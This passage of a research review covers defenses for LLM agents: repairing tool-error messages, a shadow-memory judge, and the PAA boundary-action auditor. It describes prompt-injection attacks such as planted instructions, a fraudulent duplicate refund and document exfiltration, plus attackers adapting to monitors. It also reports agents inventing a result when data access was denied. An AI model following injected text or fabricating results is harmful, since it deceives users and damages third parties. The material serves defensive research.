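Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect in the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a permanent error 95% of the time with the original message, but only 2% of the time with the failed call deleted. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. For Llama-3.1-8B, even an explicit order not to call any more tools had no effect unless the note came in a new message after the failed exchange.

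This is a small-scale version of the problem with cleaning an agent's history, since the deleted text contained evidence the agent needed. However, excluding the Llama models, keeping or deleting the failed call made almost no difference on average in the artificial test cases.

Woo and colleagues built the better form of message into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the change raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. In a small test, a coding agent lacked permission to fetch some data. With the change, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in half to two thirds of runs and invented a result in the others.

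The software used fixed rules to recognize errors. These rules gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A program that knew the exact type of each fault did 17 to 19 points better still. Advice to retry is also dangerous for actions such as payments. The software does not check whether a call is safe to repeat, and Woo and colleagues recommend giving this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat.

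None of these tests involved an attacker. A doctored invoice normally produces no error message, so it will not trigger a repair that depends on one. Wang and colleagues cite *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

### A separate memory for security

A long attack can consist of steps that each look harmless. An office assistant might find a confidential document, look up an outside contact, and email them the document. The problem is visible only when the steps are considered together, and by the last step the agent may pay little attention to the first.

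Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, used a separate model with 4 billion parameters to keep track of such facts. After each step, the model updates a short set of notes on what the user wants and what looks suspicious. Before the agent's next action takes effect, the same model reads the notes and approves or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, the run stops and the operator receives an explanation. Because the notes are short, the total amount of text processed grows linearly with the run's length, whereas it would grow quadratically if the model reread the whole run before every action.

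In one test, the attacker planted instructions tailored to the task in several of the texts the agent read. The table compares agents with and without the defense.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, shadow memory | Harmless tasks completed, no defense | Harmless tasks completed, shadow memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 0% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
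| Llama 3.3 | 92.9% | 0% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 | 92.9% | 0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The defense processed about 3,000 extra tokens per attacked task. It usually flagged the attack at the first attacked turn, with an average delay of 0.05 turns. Without the defense, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded more often the more turns they took, but with it the success rate stayed near zero even for the longest attacks, which took six turns. The checkpoint formula predicts this result for a checker that examines every step and seldom misses.

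The zeros make the result look more certain than it is. The percentages are consistent with 56 attacks per model, and a defense that let through 5% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all 56. Wang and colleagues also chose agent models known to be easy to hijack.

In another test, a malicious user led the agent through a chain of harmless-looking tool calls. The defense lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. The test had at most 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks, so 94.4% is probably 17 of 18. With a judge that had the same training but no separate notes, 16.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.8% of harmless tasks. That judge also used nearly twice as many tokens.

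Without special training, the same notes and judge stopped every attack by rejecting everything, so the agent completed no harmless tasks. When attackers knew how the trained defense worked, the attack success rate rose to 12.5%, and to 25% in the hardest test.

### Checking actions just before they take effect

A false email does no harm until the agent acts on it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, therefore check only *boundary actions*, which are messages and tool calls that would affect another system, leave a lasting change or deliver a result. In one of their examples, an agent handling refunds read a false claim that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent compared the claim with genuine order records, found that the details matched, and issued another refund of $3,612.59.

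One trial used 479 successful attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each paired with a clean run of the same task. Auditors judged 3,112 boundary actions from these runs, seeing only what had happened before each one.

The office assistant has to read invoices to pay them, so an auditor cannot block every action that depends on outside text. In these tests, that rule would have blocked between 84% and 100% of harmless actions. Liu and colleagues' auditor, PAA, divides an action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces where each value came from and why the agent chose it. It blocks the action if two conditions are met. First, text that an attacker could have written must have changed one of these parts in an important way that the user's task does not justify. Second, that text must either have steered the decision without the authority to do so or conflict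 with other evidence.

The table compares PAA with ARGUS, an earlier auditor that also traces the sources behind an action. Each cell gives the share of actions blocked among those that advance the attack, then the share blocked among harmless ones.

| Auditor and the model it used | Claude Code runs | Codex runs |
|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% / 6% | 86% / 8% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 89% / 22% | 68% / 14% |
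| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% / 33% | 47% / 16% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 53% / 43% | 55% / 31% |

ARGUS does not judge final messages, so these were counted as approved, which lowered both of its block rates. On the tool calls in the Codex runs that both auditors could judge, ARGUS with GPT-5.5 blocked 90% of attack-advancing actions, compared with 77% for PAA. It also blocked more harmless actions, 39% compared with 15%.

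With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA interrupted 5% to 7% of the clean runs that contained an action it could interrupt, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all clean runs. These runs had about three or four boundary actions each. If each boundary action independently had a 6% chance of being falsely blocked, a run with 50 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one false block.

Liu and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so they did not test what an agent does after a block or whether an operator could repair the earlier damage. The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not target the auditor.

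Their results allow a rough test of whether misses are independent, as the checkpoint formula assumes. In the attacked Codex runs, PAA with Claude Sonnet 5 made its first block at the earliest attack-advancing action in 84% of cases, at a later one of these in about 5%, and at a harmless action in another 5%. In the remaining 6% or so, it blocked nothing. PAA therefore caught fewer than half of the attacks that got past the first opportunity, whereas independent checks with an 86% success rate should have caught most of them. Some of these runs had no second opportunity, but the low figure suggests that an auditor that misses an attack once is more likely than usual to miss it again.
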